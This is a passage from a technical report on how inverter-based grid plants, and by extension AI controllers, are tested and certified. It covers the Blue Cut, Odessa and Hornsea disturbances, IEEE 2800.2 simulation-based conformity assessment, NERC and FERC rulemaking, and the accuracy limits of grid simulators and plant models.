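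Experience with inverters gives some idea of what happens when these assumptions fail. Software already determines most of the response of inverter-based resources, which are solar, wind and battery plants that connect to the grid through power electronics. Several of these plants have behaved in service in ways their tests had not shown. None of the plants described here used an AI controller.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in Southern California caused 15 faults on transmission lines. Line protection cleared each one normally, but four of the faults made large solar plants cut their output. After the worst fault, which lasted about 42 milliseconds, the grid lost 1,178 megawatts of solar power. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes the loss entirely to the plants' response, since the fault had not disconnected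 any of them. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) covers 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers.

About 700 megawatts disappeared because inverters measured a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. An inverter estimates frequency from how fast the phase of the voltage waveform advances, and a fault can make the phase jump. If it jumps by Δφ degrees during a measurement of T seconds, the estimate is wrong by roughly

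Δf = Δφ / (360 × T)

A backward phase jump of 11 degrees within 10 milliseconds looks like a drop in frequency from 60 Hz to about 57 Hz. The inverters had a trip delay of only 10 milliseconds. When manufacturers played recordings of the fault into their inverters, one model reproduced the false reading. Its manufacturer then agreed to lengthen the delay for low-frequency trips to five seconds.

About 450 megawatts more was lost to momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is outside a set range, typically 90% to 110% of nominal. These inverters took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 megawatts tripped because of overcurrent on the solar panels' side of the inverter. Guttromson and Behnke note in *Momentary Cessation* (2020) that planning models had predicted no loss of large solar plants.

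Certification was part of the cause. NERC explains that the US electrical code required solar developers, who are not utilities, to install inverters with UL 1741 certification. UL 1741 relied at the time on the 2003 edition of IEEE 1547, which was written for generators under 10 megawatts on local distribution networks, where quick disconnection protects line workers. Many manufacturers used the same requirements as default settings for plants on the transmission grid, where NERC wanted generators to stay connected. An inverter's certificate could therefore be accurate but apply to a different kind of grid from the one its plant was connected to.

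Similar losses kept happening. On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired plant near Odessa, Texas. Protection cleared the fault within three cycles, but solar plants up to 200 miles away reduced their output by 1,112 megawatts. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) attributes 389 megawatts to inverters that lost synchronism when the phase of the voltage shifted, 269 to brief overvoltages at the inverters, and 153 to momentary cessation. Feeder relays and false frequency readings caused smaller losses, and 51 megawatts remained unexplained.

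The function behind the 389 megawatts was separate from the voltage settings that engineers normally think of as ride-through settings. The NERC standard in force covered voltage and frequency protection, and owners complied by documenting that their settings were correct. NERC found that auditors checked those documents, not how the plants performed. Several owners insisted that their plants had "operated as designed".

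On 4 June 2022, another arrester failed in the same area, and solar output fell by 1,709 megawatts at 14 sites. Nine of those sites had also lost output in 2021, according to ERCOT's *Odessa Disturbance 2* (2022). Patrick Gravois, an ERCOT engineer, compares the causes plant by plant in *2022 Odessa Disturbance Update*. These plants all have inverters from the same manufacturer:

| Plant | Loss and cause in 2021 | Change made before June 2022 | Loss and cause in 2022 |
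|---|---|---|---|
| B | 150 MW, lost synchronism | Function disabled | 133 MW, phase jump |
| C/D | 64 MW, inverter overvoltage | None | 56 MW, phase jump |
| E | 21 MW, feeder relay on low frequency | None | 295 MW, inverter overvoltage |
| I/J | 205 MW, inverter overvoltage | None | 196 MW, phase jump |

At plant B, the owner had turned off the function that tripped the inverters in 2021, but a different function tripped them the next year. This one was meant to detect islanding, and it responded to a phase jump of more than 15 degrees. In total, the grid lost 385 megawatts because of it. Gravois notes that UL 1741 certification requires protection against islanding, but that the transmission grid does not require the phase-jump function and the inverters do not need it for their own safety. The function that tripped the inverters had therefore helped them pass certification. The manufacturer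 recommended raising the threshold to 35 degrees or switching the function off.

The problem recurred outside Texas in April 2023, when a fault in Utah led to another widespread loss of solar power (NERC, *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report*, 2023).

### Hornsea

Two controllers inside a single plant can conflict, as they did at the Hornsea 1 wind farm, 120 kilometres off the Yorkshire coast. At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line north of London. Protection cleared the fault in 74 milliseconds, but within another 0.3 seconds Hornsea's output fell from 799 megawatts to 62.

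Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), from Britain's energy regulator, attributes the failure to an interaction between two control systems. The onshore system, which regulates voltage where the wind farm meets the grid, responded to the voltage dip as expected. But the turbines' controllers reacted incorrectly to the voltage fluctuations that followed on the offshore network, and the two systems became unstable together.

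Ørsted, which operates the wind farm, gave its own account in National Grid ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). Reactive power swung back and forth, and the voltage on the cables between the turbines fell from 34 kilovolts to 20. The turbines increased their current to maintain full power, which takes 1.7 times as much current at the lower voltage, and their overcurrent protection shut them down.

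The turbines had the manufacturer's standard settings. But National Grid ESO reported that one transformer and one offshore circuit were out of service, which weakened the wind farm's internal network. This resembles the voltage loop above, in which a controller that is stable on a strong network oscillates on a weak one. A warning had come ten minutes earlier, when a 2% step in voltage set off a similar oscillation that died away.

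Hornsea was only one cause of the blackout that followed. A gas-fired power station failed at almost the same moment, and hundreds of megawatts of small generators disconnected. Some of them had islanding protection that trips on a phase shift of just 6 degrees, similar to the function that later caused trouble in Texas. Automatic equipment then cut off about 1.15 million customers to save the rest of the grid.

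Accounts differ on how thoroughly Hornsea had been tested. Energy UK's *Great Britain power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2023) describes the wind farm as fully modelled and physically tested, with its compliance with the Grid Code demonstrated. National Grid ESO's published compliance record shows that the operator had accepted Ørsted's simulations, including those of ride-through, and had approved voltage tests on the onshore equipment at 20% capacity. But the voltage control test at full capacity was still outstanding, as was the check that the simulation model matched the test results. Hornsea was still under construction and had only interim permission to export power.

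Ofgem criticised the operator for relying heavily on Ørsted's self-certification of such a complex connection. It also found that Ørsted and the turbine manufacturer already knew from modelling that voltage control might perform poorly at the full 1,200 megawatts. They had planned a software update for 13 August and installed it on the 10th. Their simulations had not predicted trouble at 800 megawatts, or a shutdown at any output. It is therefore far from certain that the missing tests would have caught the problem, particularly if Ørsted had run them with every circuit in service.

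### How far these failures apply to AI controllers

A defender of type testing can fairly reply that these incidents show bad standards and unfinished approvals rather than a flaw in the method. The Blue Cut inverters were certified for the wrong kind of grid, and Hornsea had no final approval. Better tests would have helped. Once manufacturers had a recording of the Blue Cut fault, they could reproduce the false frequency reading on a bench, and a laboratory could add such a recording to its tests. Many plants also rode through the same faults.

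This reply works best for the false frequency readings, where a single inverter misread a waveform that a laboratory can replay. It works less well for Hornsea, where the fault came from the interaction between two control systems and depended on which circuits were in service. Even at Odessa, where many causes were simple once engineers found them, plants failed for new reasons a year later.

Engineers never explained some of the trips in California and Texas, but they traced many others to a particular setting, such as a 10-millisecond delay or a 15-degree threshold, which the manufacturer or owner could then change. A neural network that made the same mistake might have no such setting. Engineers would probably have to retrain it or put a fixed rule around it, and then check what else had changed.

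### What type tests still establish

Type tests remain the best evidence on several points, including whether the hardware is sound. Grid simulation cannot show whether a circuit board can withstand a 5,000-volt impulse.

A laboratory can also measure how long the device takes to turn a new measurement into an action, which matters because a late action can destabilise a control loop that would otherwise settle. This is straightforward for many frozen networks, because they perform the same number of calculations whatever the input. An optimiser may need more iterations in difficult conditions, so the laboratory has to look for slow cases and check what the device does when the optimiser runs out of time.

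A laboratory can also confirm that a production unit contains the right network. It stores a few thousand inputs with the approved version's outputs, feeds the same inputs to the unit and compares the results. The stored outputs serve as a published response, but matching them shows only that the unit contains a faithful copy of the approved version, which may still be a bad controller.

Type tests can do most for safety when they check fixed limits. A designer can surround a learned controller with conventional functions that trip on overcurrent or cap its output, and a laboratory can test these against exact numbers. In the voltage loop, a controller that can inject or absorb at most 20% of its rating cannot move the voltage by more than 0.2 × X. At X = 0.15 that is 3%, whatever the controller computes. This guarantee covers only one controller, and ten of them on the same line could move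 the voltage by 30%.

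## How inverter plants came to be assessed by simulation

After the Blue Cut fire and similar disturbances, IEEE wrote two documents for solar, wind and battery plants on the transmission grid. IEEE 2800, from 2022, sets performance requirements, and IEEE 2800.2, which IEEE (2026) published on 30 June 2026, explains how to check that a plant meets them. Much of the evidence comes from running a model of the plant through simulated disturbances, so 2800.2 is the nearest precedent for certifying an AI controller using simulation.

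### Why a laboratory cannot test a plant

A large solar plant contains dozens or hundreds of inverters. Each feeds a small transformer, and cables carry the power from these to a main transformer, which raises it to transmission voltage. A separate computer, the power plant controller, measures voltage and power where the plant connects to the grid and sends instructions to the inverters. It often comes from a different manufacturer than the inverters.

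Almost all the requirements in IEEE 2800 apply on the grid side of the main transformer (Hoke, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *IEEE P2800.2 Update for i2X FIRST Post-Commissioning Workshop*), but a laboratory can test only a single inverter, at its terminals. Engineers have run field tests at up to 200 kilovolts, but a member of the 2800.2 working group said that the test equipment becomes prohibitively large and expensive (minutes, IEEE, 2023).

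The voltage at the inverters can differ a lot from the voltage on the grid side. Suppose the cables and transformers between them have a reactance of 0.15 per unit, and the inverters respond to a fault by injecting reactive current equal to their full rated current. This raises the voltage at the inverters by about 0.15 per unit, so when the grid-side voltage drops to 60% of nominal, the inverters measure about 75%. A laboratory test at 60% therefore does not reproduce what a grid voltage drop to 60% would do to the same inverter inside a plant.

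When a member asked in 2023 whether type tests would lead to certification, the working group said it did not expect them to, because most requirements apply to the plant and the type tests have no pass or fail criteria (IEEE, 2024). Another member asked who would then determine whether a plant performs as required. The group answered that this would take a combination of simulation, on-site tests and monitoring in service.

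### The type test as a source of data

The procedure has seven steps, which are easiest to follow for a single requirement. *Leveraging Voluntary Conformity Assessment Standards to Improve Interconnection, Performance, and Modeling* (Boemer, Cordova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plant that has to stay connected for up to three seconds while the grid-side voltage is below 90% of nominal.

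A laboratory still runs the type test first, much as it does under IEEE 1547.1, but now mainly to collect data for validating a computer model of the inverter. A bad result still matters, because a plant is unlikely to ride through a fault if its inverters can't. The laboratory also tests the power plant controller, for example by changing its voltage setpoint and recording the response.

An engineer then applies the same voltage dips to the manufacturer's model and compares the simulated currents with the recorded ones. The model may be a phasor-domain model, which computes the magnitude and angle of voltages and currents in steps of milliseconds, or an electromagnetic transient (EMT) model, which computes their waveforms in steps of microseconds.

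IEEE sets no numerical limit on how far the two sets of curves may differ, so the engineer decides whether the match is good enough. An earlier draft contained part of a framework for a limit, but the working group removed it after the first ballot, according to *Challenges with IEEE2800-2022, Planned Revisions* (2025), notes from the US Department of Energy's i2X FIRST forum. ESIG (2025), an association of grid engineers, lists defining an "acceptable" match among the challenges of validation.

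Working group members argued against numerical limits. A phasor-domain model is a simplification, and adjusting it to fit one recorded curve may make it less accurate for other disturbances. Jens Fortmann of HTW Berlin, however, told the group that automated comparison works in 95% of cases in Germany, where engineers use it for single units. He said it is much harder for large plants.

Germany's experience suggests that a numerical limit is feasible, at least for single units, with an engineer reviewing the exceptions. Without a numerical limit, two competent engineers could disagree about the same curves, and every later simulation depends on their judgement.

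### Simulating the whole plant

The third step is to build a model of the plant. An engineer usually represents all identical inverters as one large inverter, combines the cables and small transformers in the same way, and models the main transformer and any capacitor banks individually. If the plant has inverters from two manufacturers, the engineer combines each type separately. Combining the inverters saves a great deal of computing time, but a combined inverter has only one terminal voltage, so the model cannot show a fault that trips only the inverters at the far end of a cable.

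The fourth step, the design evaluation, is the main test of the ride-through requirement. An engineer lowers the simulated voltage on the grid side of the main transformer and checks whether the plant stays connected and responds as required. This tests the inverters, the plant controller and the equipment between them as one system, which was not possible in the laboratory.

The engineer also has to choose the grid conditions for the test. IEEE recommends the conditions that the transmission owner or operator specifies. If they specify none, the default is to test at short-circuit ratios of 2.5 and 20. The short-circuit ratio is the power that would flow into a short circuit at the plant's connection, divided by the plant's rated power, so a higher number means a stronger grid.

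Testing at these two values addresses a weakness of the volt-var test's stiff source. The grid's reactance X, on the plant's base, is roughly one divided by the ratio, so it is 0.05 at a ratio of 20 and 0.4 at 2.5. The slowed-down voltage controller in the earlier example was stable only up to X = 0.3, so it would pass on the strong grid and oscillate on the weak one.

The tests also start from different operating points. Some begin with the plant injecting or absorbing reactive power equal to about 33% of its rating, and certain tests of plants with batteries cover charging as well as discharging. One test suddenly shifts the phase of the voltage, as happened at Odessa in 2022.

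Boemer and colleagues at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) count 290 tests in the whole document, compared with 16 in the Solar Energy Industries Association's guidance on meeting NERC's ride-through standard. EPRI has also written software that takes simulated or measured responses and returns a pass or fail for each test. Software can do this because the requirement sets limits to compare the responses with, but an engineer still has to judge how well the model matches the hardware.

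The design evaluation covers very short overvoltages, repeated voltage dips and protection settings by reviewing the manufacturer's and designer's documents rather than by simulation. Overvoltage is difficult to assess because IEEE 2800 sets the limit on the grid side, while the protection that trips is usually inside the inverters. Engineers are unsure whether a combined plant model is detailed enough to relate the voltages at these two points. Overvoltages at the inverters were one of the main causes of the losses at Odessa in 2021.

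### What engineers check on site

Most of the assessment is therefore complete before the plant is running. The working group's leaders presented this change under the heading "Paradigm shift?" in slides from IEEE (2023).

In the fifth step, engineers inspect the finished plant to check that its equipment, settings and protection match the design they simulated. In DOE i2X FIRST's *Public Meeting Notes* (2026), Ryan Quint of Elevate Energy Consulting explains that developers submit early designs and default settings for the first grid studies, then change equipment later. A model can therefore pass every simulated test without matching the plant that was built. If technicians adjust the controls on site in a way that affects performance, IEEE recommends updating the model.

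Engineers then carry out commissioning tests. For example, they change the voltage setpoint and measure how the plant responds. They do not short-circuit a transmission line to see whether the plant rides through the fault. Boemer, Isaacs and Shattuck (2022) use the same two functions as examples in *IEEE P2800.2 Subgroup 3 Design evaluations*, where engineers verify voltage control by testing the plant and ride-through by modelling it.

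In the seventh step, engineers compare the commissioning measurements with the model's predictions and correct the model if necessary. The comparison provides useful but limited evidence about ride-through, because a small voltage step may not activate the functions that matter in a deep dip. The owner then monitors the plant in service. The first full test of the three-second requirement on the real plant may be a nearby fault years later.

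### The ballot

The working group had more than 170 voting members in March 2025. Manufacturers and utilities each made up 24%, consultants 16%, and plant developers and owners 10%. In the first ballot, in June 2025, 87% of voters approved the draft, above the 75% it needed. About 40 people sent 778 comments, mostly on type tests and design evaluation. In the final vote, 96% of the 231 voters were in favour, and IEEE's standards board approved the document on 12 February 2026.

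The vote shows that manufacturers, utilities and developers could agree on a simulation-based procedure, but not that the procedure identifies bad plants. IEEE published it only in June 2026, so few plants can have gone through all seven steps. However, some regions were already using similar tests.

IEEE 2800.2 is a recommended practice, written mostly with "should" where IEEE 2800 has "shall". A grid operator or regulator that wants to enforce it has to decide which recommendations to make mandatory. Jens Boemer of EPRI advises reviewing the recommendations one by one, and suggests that starting with voluntary guidance might ease adoption. Quint argues that authorities need to turn parts of the document into binding rules before much will change.

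### Why FERC did not adopt the IEEE standards

FERC had an opportunity to give the IEEE standards more weight when it issued Order 901, *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources*, in October 2023. The order directed NERC to write mandatory standards on data sharing, model validation, grid studies and plant performance, with deadlines from November 2024 to November 2026. EPRI suggested that FERC point to IEEE 2800 as an example of minimum requirements, and the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator, also asked FERC to consider it.

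FERC declined to direct NERC to reference the IEEE standards because it saw no basis for preferring IEEE's performance requirements. NERC had noted that IEEE 2800 lets a plant stop supplying current when voltage is below 10% of nominal, while NERC was planning to prohibit such momentary cessation wherever a plant must not trip. FERC left NERC free to decide whether and how to refer to the IEEE standards. Boemer and colleagues write that both FERC and NERC refused to incorporate the standards by reference, although both acknowledged their potential value.

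In the same order, FERC still told NERC to require models that reproduce how plants behave in disturbances, and to define a uniform process for verifying them. It declined to require EMT models, on the grounds that engineers use them to study individual plants and interactions between plants, not to model a whole interconnected grid. NERC's separate project on EMT modelling was on hold in August 2026, according to Texas RE, the regional reliability organisation for most of Texas.

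FERC approved NERC's new ride-through standard, PRC-029-1, in July 2025. The standard incorporates parts of IEEE 2800 but words them differently, which can change the result of a test. Suppose voltage falls to 60% of nominal for 2 seconds and then stays at 80% for another 1.5 seconds. Under IEEE 2800, the plant may trip because voltage has been below 90% for 3.5 seconds, longer than the 3 seconds required in this example. Under a strict reading of PRC-029-1, time in each voltage band counts separately, so the plant must stay connected because voltage has been between 70% and 90% for only 1.5 seconds. Even an accurate simulation of this dip can't determine whether a plant that trips has failed, because that depends on how the standard is read. EPRI recommends reading PRC-029-1 the same way as IEEE 2800.

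### New England and New York

The IEEE documents are voluntary, so regional operators decide how much of them to use. ISO New England adopted large parts of IEEE 2800 in 2023, with exceptions, and already tests the EMT models that developers submit. In July 2026 it proposed adding some of the tests from 2800.2, including one with several voltage dips in a row. Brad Marszalkowski, who supervises this work at the operator, said that running every test in the design evaluation was not currently practical. The proposal covers the clauses that matter most for the reliability of the wider grid. Committees are scheduled to vote on it in September and October.

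For requirements that are impractical to test with models, developers would sign a form stating that their design complies, and ISO New England could inspect the evidence.

New York's draft rule relies more heavily on such statements. *PRR 155* (2026), from the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC), would require developers of plants above 20 megawatts to attest to compliance when they submit their models, before commissioning, and after testing the finished plant. The attestations cover nearly the whole sequence in 2800.2, from validating the inverter model to validating the model of the finished plant. The rule would take effect in January 2027 at the earliest.

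Signed statements are easy to collect, and a false one could expose a developer to penalties or legal claims. But the draft measures compliance by whether the developer submitted the statement. After Odessa and Hornsea, NERC and Ofgem criticized a similar reliance on paperwork. A simulation is stronger evidence when the operator can rerun it, as ISO New England does for part of its list.

### Compliance simulations in Europe

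The European Union made simulation a legal requirement much earlier. Regulation 2016/631, the code that new generators have to meet before connecting, lists compliance tests and compliance simulations separately. Owners of wind and solar plants above the smallest size class have to show by simulation that the plant can ride through a fault and how quickly its power recovers afterwards. They also have to supply a validated model, which the network operator may use to run its own simulations.

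The European code also often lets an owner submit equipment certificates from an authorised certifier in place of some or all of the simulations. In Germany, accredited bodies certify the generating unit and then the plant. German requirements also apply mainly to the plant, but Fritz Santjer of FGW, which publishes the German guidelines, told the IEEE working group that assessors still use pass or fail criteria for single units. For the plant, assessors use detailed phasor-domain models.

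German practice weakens the argument that plant-level requirements rule out certification, because it shows that an independent body can certify a plant partly by simulation if someone has set the criteria and validated the model. In the United States, IEEE has supplied a procedure but no certifier, so each operator has to decide what to accept.

### What carries over to an AI controller

The most useful precedent for AI is the treatment of power plant controllers. IEEE recommends testing them either by hardware-in-the-loop testing with the physical controller or by running the controller's actual code inside the plant model, and ERCOT already requires one or the other. With the actual code, engineers don't have to recreate the control logic by hand and then argue about how well the copy matches.

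This works particularly well for a frozen neural network because the supplier can export an exact copy of the network and the software around it. Engineers still have to check delays and measurement errors on the hardware, and the rest of the plant model remains an approximation.

Plant-level criteria can also be applied to AI controllers. For a requirement such as staying connected for three seconds, engineers judge the outcome, which largely avoids the oracle problem. In principle, a solar plant with a neural network in its plant controller could go through the steps in 2800.2 today.

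But the procedure assumes that the control logic is settled. The working group did not intend laboratories to repeat a type test every time someone changes a control parameter. Ling Chen of Sungrow, an inverter manufacturer, explained that the type test should prove that the inverter implements its equations correctly, so that engineers on site only have to adjust parameters. Retraining a neural network is closer to replacing the equations than to adjusting a parameter, so a retrained controller would need more than an updated settings file.

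Boemer and colleagues also stress that conformity assessment is "NOT a System Impact / Reliability Study". The design evaluation usually models one plant connected to a simplified grid, although IEEE also allows a detailed model of a real grid. It is not designed to show whether a dozen plants will work against each other, which the operator studies separately. Manish Patel, the working group's secretary, noted that when a plant misses a requirement in service, the cause may be other plants nearby or a change in the network.

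This limitation matters more for a controller that dispatches batteries and opens switches across a region than for one inside a single plant. A regional controller has no single connection point where engineers can measure compliance, and its actions change the flows on many lines at once. Two values for grid strength would leave out most of what the controller controls, so engineers would have to simulate the region itself.

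## How accurate grid simulators are

An error in a simulation of a region's grid can let a controller pass a test it should fail. Some errors come from equations that leave out important physics, and others from wrong numbers in adequate equations, such as settings that a plant no longer uses. Choosing the right type of simulator fixes most of the missing physics, but wrong numbers have proved harder to eliminate.

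### Steady-state power flow

The simplest tool, power flow, calculates the voltages and line flows at which a grid settles. At every substation i, the power that generators supply minus the power that customers use must equal the power that leaves on the lines:

P_i = Σ_j V_i V_j (G_ij cos θ_ij + B_ij sin θ_ij)

P_i is the net power supplied at substation i, V is voltage magnitude, and θ_ij is the difference in voltage angle between substations i and j. The constants G_ij and B_ij come from the resistances and reactances of the network. A similar equation covers reactive power. The program starts with a guess and corrects it until both equations hold at every substation.

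These equations do not include time, so engineers simulate a day by solving them for a series of moments, changing the load and generation each time. Solving them once rarely takes more than a few seconds, even for a network with thousands of substations.

A power flow calculation shows whether a line will be overloaded once the grid has settled, but not whether the grid will settle. It would still return a steady voltage for the earlier voltage loop that diverged at a reactance of 0.15, because a balance point exists even though the grid never reaches it.

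### Phasor-domain simulation

Phasor-domain simulation, which tracks the magnitude and angle of voltages and currents, adds movement over time. Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, write the model as two sets of equations:

dx/dt = f(x, y, p) and 0 = g(x, y, p)

Here x contains everything that takes time to change, such as generator speeds and the internal states of controllers, y contains the network's voltages, and p contains fixed parameters such as droop settings. For a simple generator, f includes the swing equation:

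M dω/dt = P_m − P_e − D(ω − ω₀)

The generator's speed ω falls when the electrical power P_e it delivers exceeds the mechanical power P_m from its turbine. A larger inertia M slows the change, and the damping D pulls the speed back towards its normal value ω₀.

The equations in g are essentially those of power flow. The program solves them again every few milliseconds, assuming that voltages and currents in the wires adjust instantly. This method is accurate enough to show frequency falling after a power station trips, or generators in two regions swinging against each other for ten seconds.

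But the simulation contains no waveform, and it usually treats the three phases as balanced. Engineers would therefore have to add the false frequency readings from the Blue Cut fire by hand to reproduce them.

### Electromagnetic transient simulation

EMT simulation calculates the waveforms themselves. The voltage across an inductor is v = L di/dt, and the current through a capacitor is i = C dv/dt. Most programs advance these equations by a small time step h using the trapezoidal rule, which for an inductor gives

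i_new = i_old + (h / 2L)(v_old + v_new)

The program already has the old values from the previous step, so for the wires and other linear parts it only has to solve a set of linear equations for the new voltages. *Simulation and AI for Critical Infrastructure* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2024) credits the method to Dommel and names PSCAD and EMTP among the programs of this kind.

Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulations usually use time steps of tens of microseconds or less. At that resolution, engineers can see a brief overvoltage, an inverter losing synchronism, or two fast controllers interfering with each other. According to *Tuning IBR Plant EMT Models for Interconnection Requirements* (Kamel, 2026), EMT models are often the only practical way to observe and tune how a plant responds to a large disturbance.

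These simulations take a lot of computation, partly because very fast and very slow changes occur in the same model. A transient in an inverter's filter may die out in 0.1 milliseconds, while the grid's frequency takes 10 seconds to recover, a ratio of 100,000. Jia and colleagues call a model "stiff" when the corresponding ratio exceeds 10. Some integration methods need tiny steps throughout a stiff model's simulation, even after the fast transient has died out. The numerical method can also add energy that the real system does not have, so an oscillation in the results may come from the method instead of the grid.

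Even EMT models are simplified. Jia and colleagues explain that models for studying whole systems can ignore the rapid switching inside an inverter, because its filters and controls regulate average values.

### Matching the simulator to the controller

The amount of computing grows quickly from one type of simulator to the next:

| Simulator | Example of time between solutions | Solutions for one minute of grid time |
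|---|---|---|
| Power flow | 5 seconds | 12 |
| Phasor-domain | 5 milliseconds | 12,000 |
| EMT | 50 microseconds | 1.2 million |

Most tests of a congestion controller that acts every five seconds can use power flow, because the flows have usually settled before it acts again. Each simulated minute needs only 12 solutions, so testers can run a very large number of scenarios. They should repeat some in the phasor domain, particularly those where a fault occurs, a large battery changes its output suddenly, or the controller opens a switch on a heavily loaded route. In these cases the grid may lose stability before it reaches the state that power flow predicts.

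A fast inverter controller needs EMT simulation because it may respond within a single cycle. Pomarico, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) note in *TuneBench* that the amount of computing EMT simulation requires limits its use in large operational studies, so transmission operators rely mainly on phasor-domain simulation to check whether a grid would survive a disturbance. Engineers can model the area around the inverter in EMT and replace everything beyond it with a simplified equivalent, but the simulation then omits any interaction with equipment outside the boundary.

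### Connecting the real controller

In all of these simulations, the controller is software inside the model. Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces it with the real device, connected to a grid simulated in real time. To test a complete inverter, the laboratory also needs a power amplifier, which turns the simulated voltage into a real one, and a sensor, which measures the inverter's current and sends the reading back to the simulation.

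The method can expose slow processors, rounding errors and firmware bugs that a software copy may not have. But the simulator has to finish each step before the next one is due, which limits the size of the grid it can simulate. Tests also cannot run faster than real time, so on one test bench a thousand one-minute scenarios take about 17 hours, and a million would take almost two years.

The connection also adds errors. A delay of T seconds shifts a 60 Hz waveform by 360 × 60 × T degrees, so the 200 microseconds that IEEE allows in the islanding test shift it by 4.3 degrees. In the simulation, an inverter supplying 100 kilowatts and no reactive power would then appear to exchange about 7.5 kilovars as well. Engineers can correct the shift at 60 Hz, but the same delay shifts a 300 Hz component by five times as many degrees.

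The delay can even make a stable inverter oscillate. Let Z_s be the impedance of the simulated grid and Z_h that of the hardware. If the current measurement is wrong by a small amount ε, the simulated voltage changes by −Z_s × ε. The amplifier applies this change to the hardware, and the next error is

ε_next = −(Z_s / Z_h) × ε

When Z_s is larger than Z_h, the error grows with each pass around the loop. The arithmetic is the same as in the voltage loop, but here the test equipment causes the oscillation. The problem is therefore worst on weak grids, where inverter controllers most need testing. Filters can stabilise the connection, but they also change the response the laboratory is trying to measure.

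### Plant models that do not match the plants

NERC (2025) analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which solar, wind and battery plants unexpectedly reduced their output. The reductions totalled nearly 15,000 megawatts, about 10,000 of them between 2020 and 2024. NERC lists poor models and poor study practices among the causes. For several of its disturbance reports, it had examined the affected plants' models and found systematic inaccuracies. The models that owners had supplied for connection studies did not match how the plants behaved.

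If a model omits the phase-jump function that tripped plant B at Odessa in 2022, the simulated plant stays connected, however accurate the rest of the model is. According to *MOD-026-2 and ERCOT model review process* (Rose, 2026), ERCOT had required EMT models of such plants since 2015, so requiring detailed models was not enough to prevent the losses in 2021 and 2022.

In June 2024, NERC asked plant owners across North America for their settings and models. It then compared data for 150 plants from several sources, including the settings that owners reported from the field, the model files they submitted, and the model of the whole interconnected grid that planners use. The table shows how often the values matched:

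| Setting | Field and owner's model file | Owner's model file and grid-wide model | Field and grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Response gain when frequency is high | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Response gain when frequency is low | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage ride-through starts | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage ride-through starts | 52% | 66% | 37% |

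The ride-through settings in the two models match each other much more often than either matches the settings in the field. A wrong value can easily pass from an owner's file into the grid-wide model, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

These figures count mismatches but not their size, so they do not mean that 70% of plants would behave very differently from their models. Some mismatches may also be mistakes in the survey. Several owners relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill it in, and some large owners had trouble finding basic plant controller settings. Whether the mistake is in the model or the survey, someone who simulates the grid doesn't know which value to use.

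Rose, who works on grid stability at ERCOT, describes how models come to differ from the actual plants. Developers sometimes submit an idealised model of the power plant controller for early studies. Once they choose a supplier, the realistic model fails ERCOT's tests. Technicians also retune controls on site to pass commissioning tests, and the updated model then fails. Sometimes the owner and the manufacturer disagree about what the current settings are.

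Texas RE's *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027* still describes inaccurate models as an ongoing risk in 2026.

### How a wrong setting produces a false pass

The gain that matched in only 30% of cases determines how much a plant cuts its output when frequency is too high. This gain is the inverse of the droop setting, so a 5% droop corresponds to a gain of 20.

Suppose a small 60 Hz grid is running 10,000 megawatts of generators, half of them inverter plants, and all are modeled with a gain of 20. A 1 Hz rise in frequency would reduce generation by 10,000 × 20 / 60, or 3,333 megawatts. In a test, the controller opens a switch that disconnects 1,500 megawatts of demand. Ignoring dead bands and any response from the remaining demand, frequency settles 0.45 Hz above normal, so the controller passes if the limit is 0.5 Hz.

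If the inverter plants in the field actually have a gain of 10, generation falls by only 2,500 megawatts per hertz, and frequency settles 0.6 Hz above normal. The same controller action then breaches the limit. If the simulator erred in the other direction, a good controller could fail the test.

A wrong ride-through threshold can cause larger simulation errors, because a plant supplies current differently once it enters ride-through. If voltage falls to 87% of nominal, a simulated plant with a threshold of 90% changes mode, while a real one with a threshold of 85% does not. From then on, the controller under test receives measurements that the real grid would not have produced. In a closed-loop test, its responses to those measurements take the simulation further from what would have happened.

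### New duties under MOD-026-2

NERC concluded that it needed to issue a stronger alert to the industry. According to Texas RE (2025), the alert's main topics included model validation and performance tests after commissioning. NERC had acknowledged that the actions in such an alert would be voluntary.

The mandatory rules came in February 2026 with FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). One of these standards, MOD-026-2, distinguishes two checks. In model verification, the owner confirms that the model's structure and parameters agree with the plant's design and settings documents. In model validation, the owner compares simulation results with measurements. Plants need both checks because a wrong protection setting may not affect the comparison if the protection never operated during the measurements.

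NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025), the draft that went to ballot that August, requires owners of inverter plants to provide a phasor-domain model and, with some exceptions for older plants, an EMT model. The EMT model has to include every active protective function that acts on voltage, frequency or current and directly trips the inverters or the plant. The draft's examples include loss of synchronism and phase jumps, both of which tripped plants at Odessa.

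Owners also have to compare the inverter's EMT model with results from testing the hardware under large disturbances, or explain why they cannot obtain such results. A factory type test or a hardware-in-the-loop test counts. Owners then compare the plant's two models with each other. If a change to hardware, software or settings alters how the plant responds, the owner has 180 days to supply updated models.

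The evidence for the whole plant can still come from mild disturbances, like the small voltage steps in commissioning tests. On the grid that covers eastern North America, the draft accepts a frequency deviation of 0.04 Hz for validating frequency control.

Another gap is that owners do not have to provide an EMT model for a plant that was operating before the standard took effect if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Six grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, objected that this shifts the modeling work to planners, who know less about the equipment. FERC sided with NERC, which argued that owners would have to stress their plants to build a model and that planners could use generic models instead. FERC expects the exemption to affect few plants.

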